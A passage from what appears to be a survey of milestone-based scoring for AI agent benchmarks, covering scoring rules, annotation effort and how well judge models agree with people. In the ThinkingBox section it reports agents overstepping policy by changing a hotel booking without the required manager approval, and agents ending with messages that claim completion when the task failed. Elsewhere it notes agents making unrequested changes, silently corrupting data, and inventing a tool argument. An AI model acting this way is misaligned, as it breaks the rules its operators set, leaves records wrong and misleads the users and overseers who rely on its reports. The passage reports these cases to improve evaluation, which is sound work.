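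In the best setting, 102 failures remained after correction. The most common cause, in 32 of them, was the agent scrolling up and down without finding anything new. In 13 runs the agent ran out of actions before it finished exploring, and in another 13 it answered too early.

The reviewers could analyse progress in 40 of the failed runs that used up all their actions. Peak progress in these runs averaged 56.2%. Eight reached at least 80%, and none reached 100%. By contrast, the agent's own notes reported a complete task in seven of the 102 failures. Average gains by step, which also come from such notes, fell from 23.6 points for the first action to 4.2 by the sixth. This is at best a rough indication that agents make most of their progress early.

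Gan and colleagues don't report how often progress fell or by how much. Their audit provides a usable definition of a reversible score, but it doesn't show that such a score would rank agents differently from one that never takes credit away.

### Milestones that depend on each other

Many tasks have a partly fixed order. The robot must open the drawer before it puts the bottle in, but it could pick up the bottle before or after opening the drawer (if it has a free hand). A milestone graph represents this with arrows from each milestone to those that must come later. Milestones with no arrow between them can be reached in either order.

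X2Real uses the graph to decide when to check a milestone. A milestone *v* is complete at time *t* if

- it was already complete at the previous step, or
- all the milestones that must come before it are complete and its own condition now holds.

The first part of X2Real's rule lets the robot keep its credit for opening the drawer after it closes the drawer again. The second part prevents unearned credit. The drawer starts closed, so a program that checked every condition from the beginning would immediately credit the robot with closing it. Under X2Real's rule, the program checks whether the drawer is closed only after the bottle is inside.

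Suppose that in the office task C requires B, because the chart should show sales without duplicates. The agent completed B before it drew the chart, and under X2Real's rule B stays complete. C therefore counts even though the chart contains the duplicates, and the run scores 0.75 if all milestones have equal weight. The requirement was meant to keep duplicates out of the chart, but it only checks that the agent cleaned the file at some point before drawing.

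A stricter rule requires B to still hold. WebArena-Pro, for instance, counts a check as failed if its prerequisite fails. Under this rule, B fails at the end of the office run because the duplicates are back, and C fails because it depends on B. Only A passes, so the score is 0.25. The same run can therefore score 0.75 or 0.25, depending on how "C requires B" is interpreted.

*CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the first kind of rule to 120 tasks on a Linux computer and an Android phone. Its completion ratio is the share of milestones completed. A single GPT-4o agent and a team of GPT-4o agents divided by device both finished 14.2% of the tasks, but the single agent had a completion ratio of 38.0% and the team 33.3%. Xu, Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage of the finer score. A second GPT-4o team, divided by function, had a completion ratio of 34.0% and finished the most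 tasks, 15.0%, though only one more than the other two.

#### The cost of a strict order

An agent that fails one early milestone can lose a lot of credit under a graph rule, even if it does the rest well. *Asuka-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, measures this effect by scoring the same outputs with and without blocking tasks whose prerequisites fail. It treats a prerequisite as met when half of its criteria pass. This threshold cut the loss from blocking about tenfold, leaving final scores only slightly lower than without a graph. Skipping the blocked tasks also reduced the text that the evaluating model had to process by 23–26%.

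Shi and colleagues enforce order in their machine-made graphs for another reason, to keep agents from collecting credit for later milestones out of sequence. This matters more when the score is also a training reward, because the agent is then rewarded for doing so. When a benchmark tests finished software, it may not matter which part the agent wrote first.

Some benchmarks make a group's score depend on its most important milestones. In the web benchmark Mind2Web 2, a group scores 0 if any critical item in it scores 0. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint editing, rejected this rule because it often gave no credit for real progress. In one example, the agent added the circle that a diagram needed but put it in the wrong place and didn't update the rest of the diagram. Mind2Web 2's rule would score this 0, while PPT-Eval's replacement gives some proportional credit. In the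 office task, making D critical would reduce the score to 0, the same as the success rate.

### ToolSandbox: matching and forbidden events

Lu and colleagues also use a milestone graph, but their program looks for the best match between the graph and the run after the run has ended. For the text message that the agent has to send while cellular service is off, the graph has four milestones:

1. The settings database shows the service as on.
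2. The agent searches for the contact with the correct arguments.
3. The agent calls the message tool with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message with the right number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The first two can come in either order. The program considers all the ways of assigning milestones to turns that respect the arrows, and keeps the one with the highest average similarity:

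score = max over permitted assignments *f* of (1/*m*) × Σᵢ sim(milestone *i*, turn *f*(*i*))

Suppose the agent finds the contact, tries to send the message, gets an error, turns the service on and tries again. Two turns resemble milestone 3. The first attempt came before the service was on, so the program can't use it together with milestone 1, but it can use the second. The agent gets full marks despite the failed attempt. Lu and colleagues measure efficiency separately, by counting turns.

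Similarity also allows partial credit within a milestone. To compare a database entry with the expected one, the program computes a similarity for each field and takes the geometric mean. If the phone number matches exactly and the text has a similarity of 0.64, the entry scores √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8. If the other three milestones are fully met, the run scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.95. If the phone number is wrong, the entry scores 0 no matter how closely the text matches.

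The office run matches A, B and C in the right order and misses D, so it scores 0.75. Lu and colleagues can catch work that is later undone by having a milestone require that a certain database stay unchanged after an earlier milestone. If C had this requirement for the sales file, overwriting the file would make C fail and the score would be 0.5. But whoever writes the milestones would have to foresee that an agent might overwrite the file.

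ToolSandbox also defines forbidden events, which it calls minefields. The program matches the run against a graph of these events in the same way as it does for milestones. If the resulting similarity is 0, the milestone score stands, but if it is any higher, the whole run scores 0. If overwriting the file had been a forbidden event, the office agent would also have lost its credit for A and C. The rule treats small and serious violations alike, and a harmless action that partly matches the description of a forbidden event also reduces the score to 0.

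ToolSandbox uses forbidden events mainly for tasks that are impossible because a necessary tool is missing. In one such task, the agent can't find out the current time. GPT-4 made up a time and passed it to the tool that calculates the difference between two dates. That call was forbidden because any argument the agent could supply was bound to be wrong, so the run scored 0.

#### Credit for doing nothing

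An agent can avoid every forbidden tool call by making no calls at all. On the 224 impossible scenarios, Mistral-7B averaged 76.8 out of 100, while GPT-4o averaged 42.0. On scenarios that require several tool calls, Mistral-7B averaged 9.5 and GPT-4o averaged 80.1. Lu and colleagues attribute weak models' good results on impossible tasks to their poor tool use.

This side effect is large enough to change the ranking. The impossible scenarios make up 22% of the benchmark but provide 56% of Mistral-7B's total score. Mistral-7B scores higher than Command R+ overall (29.8 against 24.7), but lower when the impossible scenarios are excluded (16.8 against 21.8). Forbidden events help detect reckless agents, but their results need a separate column, because otherwise a harmless agent and a capable one can end up with similar averages.

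#### From a score back to pass or fail

Researchers sometimes turn milestone scores back into a success rate, and the cutoff they choose can defeat the purpose of the milestones. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows an earlier study in counting a ToolSandbox scenario as a success if its score exceeds 0.55. By that standard, the office run, at 0.75, would be a success even though the manager never received a chart. According to *AgentTime* (2026), OSWorld 2.0 also awards partial credit for checkpoints but counts a task as a success only at 1.00. Two success rates based on milestones may therefore not be comparable.

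### The office run under each rule

| Rule | Score | Order | Value of milestones | Work later undone | Agents it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything ever reached (AgentBoard) | 0.75 | free | equal | keeps its credit | those that get far, even if they damage earlier work |
| Current state (WebArena-Lite audit) | 0.5 | free | equal unless the task sets weights | loses its credit | those that preserve their results |
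| Points and completion bonus (TheAgentCompany) | 0.25 or 0.375 | free unless a check requires it | set by people, with half the score for finishing | depends on the check | those that finish tasks |
| Graph, prerequisite met once (CRAB) | 0.75 | partly fixed | equal | keeps its credit | those that follow the expected order |
| Graph, prerequisite must still hold (WebArena-Pro's rule at the end of the run) | 0.25 | dependencies matter | equal | loses its credit and that of later work | those that protect early steps |
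| Best match with forbidden events (ToolSandbox) | 0.75, or 0 after a forbidden event | partly fixed | equal | keeps its credit unless a special condition applies | cautious ones, including some that do very little |

The choice of rule can change which of two agents scores higher. A second agent downloads the sales file, removes the duplicates and stops. A and B hold at the end, so it scores 0.5 under either graph rule, whether credit is given for everything reached or only for the current state. The first agent beats it 0.75 to 0.5 if credit is permanent, ties with it if only the current state counts, and loses 0.25 to 0.5 if C needs B to still hold.

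Whether the first agent is ahead depends on how useful its chart is. Someone who only needs the general trend may be happy with a few duplicate rows, but an accountant would need somebody to find the error. Whoever writes the milestones can settle this without changing the scoring rule, by defining C as "there is a chart of the sales without duplicates". The first agent then never reaches C, and even a benchmark that keeps all credit gives both agents 0.5.

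## How much labour do hand-written milestones take, and how much can a judge model take over?

People have to think of each milestone, such as "a chart of the sales without duplicates", and write it down. They also have to check it, decide whether each run has reached it, and repair it when a website or program changes. A judge model can now do most of the deciding, which is the largest job when a benchmark tests many agents, but people still do most of the other work.

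### Writing and checking

Ma and colleagues don't say how many hours they spent on AgentBoard, but the five tasks that rely entirely on subgoals contain 416 environments with an average of three to six subgoals each, or about 1,700 subgoals in total. Many are variations on a few patterns, since AlfWorld has only six kinds of household task. One person was in charge of the labels for each of the benchmark's nine tasks, and at least two others checked them.

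The inspectors played the task through an interface that showed the score after every action. If an inspector picked up the egg and the score didn't move, or if the score rose for no good reason, the inspector reported the environment. Other annotators then discussed whether to change the subgoals. Playing through a task tests a subgoal and its text pattern together, but only along the route the inspector takes.

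The labels went through three rounds of checks. First, annotators rechecked everything they had labelled. Then two people per task inspected a sample of 5 to 10 items from its different sub-tasks and counted those with errors. Finally, someone who knew all the tasks well reviewed another sample.

In the second round, the inspectors found errors in 25% of the Jericho games they sampled, 10% of the AlfWorld problems, 5% of the planning puzzles and 4.2% of the BabyAI problems. They found none in the other five tasks. The annotators had missed all these errors in their own review. Jericho probably had the highest error rate because every text adventure has its own plot, so annotators can't reuse subgoals from one game in the next.

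The percentages are rough, though, because the samples are small. The 10% for AlfWorld may mean one problem out of ten, and the 25% may mean two games out of eight. The BabyAI sample must have been larger, since 4.2% fits one error in 24. The zeros are uncertain too. If ten sampled WebArena problems contain no errors, the error rate among all 245 could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

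When the inspectors found an error, the team looked for its cause and corrected every environment with a similar one. The finished benchmark should therefore have fewer errors than the second round found, but Ma and colleagues give no error rate for the third round, so it is hard to say how many fewer.

Xu, Song and colleagues report spending about 3,000 person-hours on the 175 tasks of TheAgentCompany, or about 17 hours per task. This includes designing, programming and testing the tasks, so the checkpoints alone took less.

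Ma and colleagues warned that more complex tasks would need more subgoals, and more detailed ones, and this has happened. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have an average of 27 checkpoints, according to Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training data. The median task would take a person about an hour and a half.

### Where OSWorld-Pro's 5,000 hours went

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 305 tasks on Linux computers, with 2,814 subgoals, and reports more than 5,000 person-hours of human work. Most of that time went on work other than writing subgoals, so the average of almost two hours per subgoal overstates how long it takes to write a line such as "Add an agenda slide".

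A language model wrote the first draft of the subgoals. DeepSeek-V4-Pro received the goal of each task and the programs it involves, with instructions to split the goal into parts. Each part had to have one objective, need only one program and be either done or not done. The guidelines for annotators give a simple example, in which the agent has to add a closing slide to a presentation:

1. open the presentation;
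2. create a slide at the end;
3. change its title to "Closing remarks";
4. save the file under a new name.

People employed by an outside company then checked the drafts. They rated each goal for clarity and safety on a scale from 1 to 5 and skipped the task if it scored below 5. They corrected subgoals that were irrelevant, missing, duplicated or out of order. They also dropped tasks whose subgoals didn't build on one another, such as opening a video and then an unrelated document. Wang and colleagues don't report how often people had to change the model's drafts.

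After that came the labelling. For each task there was a recorded run by an agent, and an annotator went through it step by step, answering four questions:

- Which subgoal is the agent working on?
- Is that subgoal feasible in this environment?
- Does the step make progress towards it?
- Does the step complete it?

A reviewer labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's answers, then compared the two versions and commented on the differences. If the two disagreed on more than 5% of the steps, the annotator had to rework the run. The project required its 25 annotators and reviewers to have a university degree and at least six months' experience of labelling computer-use agents. An annotator still needed 5 to 20 hours per task, depending on the number of steps.

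Labelling steps almost certainly took more of the 5,000 hours than correcting subgoals, although Wang and colleagues don't give separate figures. The recorded runs average 55.1 steps, or about 16,800 steps in all. Four labels per step make about 67,200, and the benchmark contains 67,264 labels. The published count therefore consists of step labels, which Wang and colleagues say took over 5,000 hours to collect. If correcting a list of subgoals took half an hour, which is a guess, all 305 lists would have taken about 150 hours, or 3% of the total. Even two hours per list would come to only 12%.

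OSWorld-Pro and TheAgentCompany took similar amounts of labour per task, 16 and 17 hours, but for different results. For TheAgentCompany, Xu, Song and colleagues built tasks with checking programs that can score any number of agents. The OSWorld-Pro figure covers labels for one recorded run of each task, so a new agent's runs would need new labels. When Wang and colleagues tested 14 models on all the OSWorld-Pro tasks, they used a judge model for the 4,270 runs. Labelling those runs by hand, with the same double-checking, would have taken around 70,000 person-hours.

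### How well the judge matches people

The first version of the judge received one step and one subgoal at a time and decided whether the agent was working on that subgoal. An average run has 55 steps and nine subgoals, so this takes about 500 requests, not counting follow-up questions. A second version put all the subgoals in one request and needed only one request per step. Each request also listed the subgoals the agent had worked on earlier, so the requests had to run one after another, which was slow.

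In the final version, the judge receives the whole run in one request, including a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and the action for each step, and returns all the labels at once. A request can contain hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 megabytes. Of the models Wang and colleagues tried, only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family could handle requests this large. The family's three versions are Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least expensive.

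The table compares these judges, each at its highest reasoning setting, with the human reviewers, using the annotators' labels as the correct answers. The first four rows are macro-F1 scores out of 100. An F1 score is high if a judge finds most of the cases it should find and raises few false alarms. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

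| | Human reviewers | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step is aimed at | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| Whether that subgoal is feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 58.9 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 97.6 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| Subgoals with the correct final outcome (%) | 95.6 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 91.2 |
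| Cost of judging all 305 runs | not given | $249.60 | $155.04 | $15.45 |

The fifth row matters most for a milestone score because it measures how often the judge and the annotators agree on which subgoals the agent had completed by the end. Sol agreed with the annotators on 94.1% of the subgoals, and the reviewers agreed with them on 95.6%. Sol disagreed on about 166 subgoals and the reviewers on about 124. A judge that marked every subgoal as completed would have agreed with the annotators on about 65%.

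The human figure may be a little too high. Annotators revised their labels after reading the reviewers' comments, and Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether they compared the reviewers with the original or the revised labels. If they used the revised labels, the reviewers had influenced the answers they were measured against, and Sol's performance may be even closer to an independent person's than the table suggests.

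Even a small error rate on subgoals can produce a substantial error rate on whole tasks. OSWorld-Pro's main score counts a task as a success only if the agent completes every feasible subgoal, so a single wrong verdict can turn a success into a failure. If errors were spread at random, Sol would make at least one mistake in 42% of tasks with nine subgoals, and a human reviewer would in 33%. Errors probably cluster in confusing runs, so the real shares should be lower. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the judge assesses a whole task correctly, but they found that its estimate of the share of subgoals completed was off by an average of 7 percentage points per task, compared with 4 for the reviewers.

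#### Feasibility

The judge was much worse at recognising infeasible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist in the agent's version of the program or opening a file that isn't there. The annotators considered the subgoal infeasible at 15.3% of the steps, while Sol did so at only 5.1%. Sol's macro-F1 score was 61.9, which is closer to the score of about 46 that a judge would get by calling every subgoal feasible than to the reviewers' 91.6.

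More reasoning didn't help. With reasoning switched off, Sol scored 67.5 and labelled 9.7% of the subgoals infeasible. Wang and colleagues suspect that judging feasibility is partly subjective, because an option in an unopened submenu seems not to exist. That can explain only part of the gap, since the human reviewers had the same screenshots and mostly agreed with the annotators.

The weakness affects the benchmark less than it might, because Wang and colleagues use the annotators' verdicts to decide which subgoals an agent has to complete. This human work is still needed, but it is incomplete. The annotators judged feasibility only for subgoals the recorded agent attempted, which left 23.1% of subgoals unjudged. If a stronger agent reaches one of these and finds it impossible, the existing labels will still count it as required.

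Sol also had trouble deciding whether a step made progress. If an agent adds a function to a program but introduces a bug at the same time, either answer is defensible. Such ambiguity doesn't affect a score that counts only completed subgoals, but it makes statistics such as the share of useful clicks less reliable.

#### Longer runs and related models

The judge's accuracy is known only for runs with human labels, the longest of which has 149 steps. Agents in the benchmark could take up to 250 steps, and one model, MiniMax M3, averaged 201, so many of its runs must have been longer than 149 steps.

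Sol may also favour its own runs or those of related models. It ranked itself below four other models, which Wang and colleagues find reassuring, but it could still have given itself too many points. Comparing human and machine verdicts separately for each agent would settle the matter.

#### What the judge costs

The $249.60 for Sol covers the tokens for one pass over the 305 labelled runs, or about 82 cents per run, at OpenAI's list prices and without discounts for repeated text. It doesn't include the cost of running the agents or of testing the dozens of prompts that Wang and colleagues tried before the final one. It also excludes the work of the annotators, whose labels are needed to measure the judge's accuracy.

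Running an agent often costs more than judging it. As an agent, Sol used $9.56 worth of tokens per task, and Claude Opus 5 used $3.36. But Qwen 3.8 27B cost only 15 cents per task, so a verdict from Sol would cost several times as much as the run itself. Using Terra as the judge instead would cut the judging cost by 38% with almost no loss of accuracy. Luna costs only 5 cents per run as a judge, but it would get about 250 subgoals wrong instead of 166.

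### Reading a run in segments

Older models couldn't read a long run all at once. *AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested phone agents on tasks averaging 26 steps and used GPT-4o as the judge, giving it ten steps at a time to reduce errors.

Annotators split each of the 571 tasks into parts whose completion they could verify, then carried out the task on a phone. At the end of each part, they recorded the page they had reached and its key elements. Each milestone record contains a description, a screenshot, and the position, text and state of the key element, for example a selected tab.

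Imagine that an agent has to search for phones in a shopping app (A), set a price filter (B) and a brand filter (C) in either order, and put a phone in the basket (D). It does this in 30 steps. The judging might go as follows:

| Steps that GPT-4o reads | Milestones it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | A | reached at step 4 |
| 5–14 | B and C | B reached at step 8, C at step 11 |
| 12–21 | D | not reached |
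| 21–30 | D | reached at step 26 |

When GPT-4o finds a milestone, the next segment begins just after the step where the agent reached it. If GPT-4o is looking for several milestones together, such as B and C, the next segment begins after the step where the agent reached the last of them. If GPT-4o doesn't find a milestone, it looks for the same one in the next segment, which overlaps with the previous one by one step.

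The procedure keeps each request short, but missing an early milestone can mean missing all the later ones too. Suppose GPT-4o misses A in the first segment. It then checks the rest of the run for A and never gets to B, C and D, so the agent would score 0 for a perfect run. If the judge checked the whole run for each milestone separately, missing A would lower the score by only a quarter.

We don't know how often this happens, because Cao and colleagues report no comparison between GPT-4o's verdicts and those of people. They argue that judging short segments is more reliable than judging a whole run in one request, but give no figures for this either. The best agent completed 12.7% of the tasks and reached an average of 50.5% of the milestones. Both numbers depend on the judge, since a task counts as complete when GPT-4o has found all its milestones. If GPT-4o often missed milestones that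 the agents had reached, the agents did better than these numbers indicate.

Even with the judge, testing on the whole benchmark cost too much, so Cao and colleagues ran the agents on 110 randomly selected tasks. Many commercial apps don't work properly in a simulated phone, so the team preferred real devices and had to reset them before each round of experiments.

### Grading notes

The judge model in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* works from plain-language grading notes such as "Agent should enable Wifi". For each note, it reads the task and the record of the run, gives a short argument, and marks the note's subgoal as complete or incomplete. It repeats this several times, and the most common verdict is final.

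The study's notes for 37 ToolSandbox scenarios came from milestones that Lu and colleagues had already written by hand. GPT-4.1 turned these milestones into sentences, and people reviewed and corrected them. For the airline and shop tasks of another benchmark, τ²-bench, the study reused statements already in the benchmark. The judge therefore saved programming work, but not the work of deciding what the milestones should be.

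Translating milestones into sentences can change what they are worth. In one scenario, the agent has to find out which city the user is in while the phone is in low-battery mode. There are seven notes:

1. low-battery mode is off;
2. Wi-Fi is on;
3. the agent turned on Wi-Fi after turning off low-battery mode;
4. location services are on;
5. the agent turned on location services after turning off low-battery mode;
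6. the agent called the location tool;
7. the agent told the user the city, Cupertino.

The third and fifth notes are about the order of events, which ToolSandbox represents with arrows between milestones. Because they are scored as separate notes, an agent that turns on Wi-Fi and location services at the right time gets credit twice for each. If it then stops without looking up the city, it scores 5/7, or 0.71. Without the two notes about order, it would score 3/5, or 0.6.

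#### Agreement with people

The study compared the judge, GPT-4.1, with human raters on 274 subgoals from runs by four agents. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount of agreement one would expect by chance. The values for τ²-bench's airline tasks and for ToolSandbox were:

| Agent | Airline tasks | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
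| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Most of these values are high, but each is based on only 27 to 42 subgoals. The study counted cases that a rater considered ambiguous as agreement with the judge, which can only have raised the values.

The two lowest values are for GPT-4.1, the only agent that was judged by its own model. This could be a sign of favouritism, but a few cases are enough to produce such a difference. If the judge and the rater each mark 37 of 40 subgoals as complete and disagree on two, they agree 95% of the time, but kappa is only 0.64, because two raters who mark nearly everything as complete would often agree by chance.

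Repeating the judgement also identifies runs where the judge's answers vary, which a person can then check. When an agent attempted one airline task 20 times, the judge's answers varied noticeably for only two of the runs, so a person could check those two instead of reading all 20. This won't catch cases where the judge makes the same mistake every time, so a few of the runs with stable verdicts need checking too.

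#### What the record leaves out

A judge that reads only the record of a run can't detect changes that don't appear in it. If a tool reports that it has updated a contact but the update silently fails, the judge can't detect the failure. ToolSandbox's own program would catch it because it checks the database. The study acknowledges this limitation, which is a good reason to keep programmed checks wherever the state of the environment is easy to inspect and to use a judge for the rest. OSWorld 2.0 combines the two and, according to Snorkel AI, limits language-model judging to less than half of the scoring.

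### Keeping milestones current

A correct milestone can stop working when a website changes. If a shop changes the addresses of its search pages, a check for the old address will fail every agent. *WebCanvas* (2024), by Pan, Kong and colleagues, is exposed to this problem because its agents work on live websites. Its test set has 542 tasks with 2,439 key nodes, which are steps that an agent has to pass through whichever route it takes. A redesign could break any of these, and there are about 4.5 per task. Pan and colleagues therefore published tools that let other people record new key nodes and help keep the old ones up to date.

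The original OSWorld is an example of how much work upkeep can take. It has 369 tasks on a desktop computer and grades the end state, without separate milestones. Fifteen months after its release, XLANG, the lab behind it, announced that a team of about ten people had spent roughly two months verifying and addressing more than 300 pieces of feedback. If all of them worked full time, that is 20 person-months, or about 3,200 hours, as much as Xu, Song and colleagues spent creating TheAgentCompany. The OSWorld team may have worked fewer hours, and some of the effort went into general improvements. But a benchmark with several milestones per task has more conditions that can go wrong.

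A benchmark can avoid such repairs by using websites that don't change. OSWorld 2.0 uses its own copies of 31 common websites instead of the live internet. The team has to build and host the copies, which will gradually look less like the real sites, but a checkpoint that works on them today should still work next year.

The judge in AndroidLens might also reduce maintenance. It is told to use a milestone's screenshot only for reference, since the same app can look different depending on the version and the phone's settings. The content still has to match, so a page for the "Xiaomi 16" doesn't count if the task is about the "Xiaomi 15". The annotators also chose details that were unlikely to change later in the run. A judge with these instructions might still recognise a button that has moved or changed colour, while a program that looks for it in a fixed place would fail. Cao and colleagues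 haven't tested how well their milestones still work after the apps are updated, so it isn't clear how much maintenance this saves.

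## Which valid behaviour do fixed milestones miss?

Even a list of milestones with no errors can leave gaps. An agent may lose credit for finishing the task by a valid route that skips a listed milestone. It may also reach every milestone but change an unrelated customer's record, which nobody thought to forbid. Most tasks that people give agents have no written milestones.

### Valid routes that skip a milestone

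Some of the science tasks in AgentBoard originally had several solutions. For example, an agent could vaporise a liquid with a stove or a blast furnace. Ma and colleagues saw this as a problem because the same situation could have two progress rates. Suppose the stove route has four milestones, the furnace route has two, and both begin with putting the liquid in a pot. An agent that has filled the pot has completed a quarter of the stove milestones but half of the furnace milestones.

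Ma and colleagues solved the problem by changing the tasks. The agent now had to vaporise the liquid with a stove, so one list was enough. They made changes of this kind to 36 of the 90 ScienceWorld tasks and 4 of the 112 BabyAI tasks. That is 40 of 1,013 environments, or 3.9%, in line with their statement that the changes affect less than 5% of the benchmark. The changed tasks also carry just under 5% of the weight in the overall score, because ScienceWorld counts for only a ninth of it. The changes matter more for the ScienceWorld results alone, because 40% of those tasks differ from the originals.

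A single list of subgoals still allows an agent to take different routes. In one BabyAI problem, the agent has to go to a red ball that is behind it. It can turn round and go straight there, or go past a grey box first. Both runs reach the subgoals "find a red ball" and "go to the red ball", so the agent loses no credit for the detour. It loses credit only if it finishes without reaching a listed subgoal.

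#### Two versions of the same task

The task of freezing orange juice shows how much a rewrite can change.

| | Original | AgentBoard's version |
|---|---|---|
| Room | not given | the kitchen |
| Tools | not given | metal pot, freezer, thermometer, fridge |
| Other instructions | first use the "focus" command on the juice | monitor the temperature until the juice changes state, then examine it |
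| Subgoals with most of the credit | focus on the juice; juice is liquid; juice is solid | agent moves to the kitchen; freezer is open; fridge is open; thermometer shows a temperature; agent sees solid juice |
| Subgoals with little credit | be where the juice is; have it alone in a container; have it in the fridge; have it in the freezer; cool it by at least 5 °C | none |

The new text tells the agent to monitor the temperature of "the water", although the task is about juice. Presumably the sentence comes from a similar task and nobody adapted it.

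Ma and colleagues write that their changes only make annotation easier and don't affect the difficulty of the tasks. They give no measurements to support this, and the two texts make it doubtful. ScienceWorld has eight rooms, and with the original text the agent has to work out where to go. Elsewhere in the paper, they defend the subgoal of being in the same place as the juice because it helps to test navigation and common sense. The new text identifies the room and names the freezer and the thermometer, so the agent no longer has to work these out.

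In other ways the new version is harder, because it adds a temperature reading and a final inspection. The changes might roughly cancel out, but probably not for every model, since the hints help models that explore badly and the added steps hurt models that skip instructions. A simple test would be to give the same agents both versions and count how often the juice ends up frozen.

If the rewriting had raised the success rate on the 36 tasks by 20 percentage points, it would have raised the ScienceWorld success rate by 8 points and the AgentBoard average by 0.9. All the models in AgentBoard received the same texts, so comparing them with each other is still reasonable, but comparing their results with scores from the original ScienceWorld would be a mistake.

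#### Is every subgoal necessary?

Restricting rooms and tools was meant to make every listed subgoal necessary, but this only partly worked for the juice. The agent has to go to the kitchen (if it starts elsewhere) and open the freezer. It has to open the fridge only if the juice is in there, and the task doesn't say where the juice is. If the juice is on the counter, the agent can put it straight in the freezer.

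An agent can freeze the juice without using the thermometer. If it takes the juice from the fridge, puts it in the freezer, waits and then sees solid juice, it has done the job, but it has reached only four of the five subgoals and scores 0.8. As shown earlier, an agent that leaves the juice liquid can get the same score.

The fifth subgoal is met only when a text pattern matches what the agent sees, so the agent has to look at the result. If it leaves the juice in the freezer long enough to solidify but stops without checking, it gets no credit for this subgoal.

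These deductions are defensible because the new text asks the agent to monitor the temperature and examine the juice. But those instructions seem to be there at least partly to suit the scoring, and a person who wanted frozen orange juice would hardly mind that the agent hadn't used a thermometer.

### Damage that nobody listed

Milestones usually describe what should happen, so they measure little of what else an agent did. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, mentions agents that deliver the correct result but silently corrupt their data, for instance by overwriting the table they are working on. If the milestones are to load the table, calculate an average and report it, such a run gets a full score, even though the next person to use the table gets wrong results.

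Breaches of policy are just as easy to miss. Microsoft's ThinkingBox tests agents on office tasks in which they talk to a simulated user and change records in a database. In an example from Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a traveller wants to swap a suite for a deluxe room in a $1,450 hotel booking. The company's rules require a manager's approval first, but Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, changed the room without it in 15 of 20 attempts. The agent also refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller everything was done.

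Someone who wrote milestones from the traveller's request might list exactly those four things, and all 15 runs would score 1. To avoid this, that person has to know the policy, which is 3,684 words long for the travel tasks (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the ThinkingBox paper).

Microsoft also reports that twelve models made 121,680 attempts at the benchmark's 507 tasks, and 79,853 of the attempts failed. In 43.3% of the failures, the agent had made a change that nobody asked for. The database had a wrong value in 77.6% of the failures and lacked a required change in 25.4%. These groups overlap, so a good list of milestones would have caught many of the runs with unwanted changes through their other errors.

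The published figures don't show how many runs did everything required and then did something extra. At most, this could account for about 21% of the failures, or 17,000 runs, because the final database was wrong in 98.95% of failures and most of those had a wrong value.

### Grading the result or the process

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic leans towards judging agents by what they achieve rather than how they achieve it. It warns against checking that an agent made certain tool calls in a certain order, which it found "too rigid" because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers didn't foresee.

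The advice is less sweeping than it may sound. Anthropic says that grading the product is "often better", and its objection is to very specific steps, not to milestones in general. The very next paragraph recommends partial credit, and the support agent in its example earns some for verifying the customer, which is a step on the way. A sample test for a refund task even requires three tool calls: one to verify the customer's identity, one to refund no more than $100, and one to send a confirmation. (The sample is there to show the range of possible checks.)

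One of Anthropic's own examples complicates the case for grading results instead of steps. In a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. Tests in the original τ-bench compare the final state of a database with the expected one. If this test did too, the agent failed a check of its result, so grading results wouldn't have helped. The airline might also disagree that the solution was valid and see it as harmful to the company.

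Checks of results can be brittle in other ways. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected 96.12 because it required 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed such problems and gave the model less restrictive agent software. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the increase came from each change.

#### The case for checking records

ThinkingBox takes the preference for results further. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. A test that follows one expected route might require four calls in order:

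1. get the booking;
2. get the customer's profile;
3. change the booking;
4. update the support ticket.

An agent could sensibly look at the ticket first, skip the profile or repeat a request after a temporary error. Any of these would fail the test. ThinkingBox instead checks that the request is in the booking and that the ticket is closed with the right resolution. If a task has *m* checks and *c*ᵢ is 1 when check *i* passes and 0 when it doesn't, the result is

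*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

A single failed check makes the whole result 0. Some requirements, such as telling the guest that a quiet room isn't guaranteed, leave no trace in the database. A judge model checks these by answering a narrow yes-or-no question about the agent's final response. Only 30 of the 507 tasks have such checks.

The best reason to check records is that a run can look complete when it isn't. In 67% of the failed attempts Microsoft analysed, the agent had called a tool that changes records, received no explicit error from its last tool call and ended with a message suggesting it was done. Someone skimming the runs would have missed many of these failures.

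ThinkingBox can't show that checking results is enough for every task, though, because Li, Ko and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to accept different routes, but it also excludes tasks in which the route matters. Like the changes to ScienceWorld, removing these tasks fits the benchmark to the scoring method.

#### The case for checking the process

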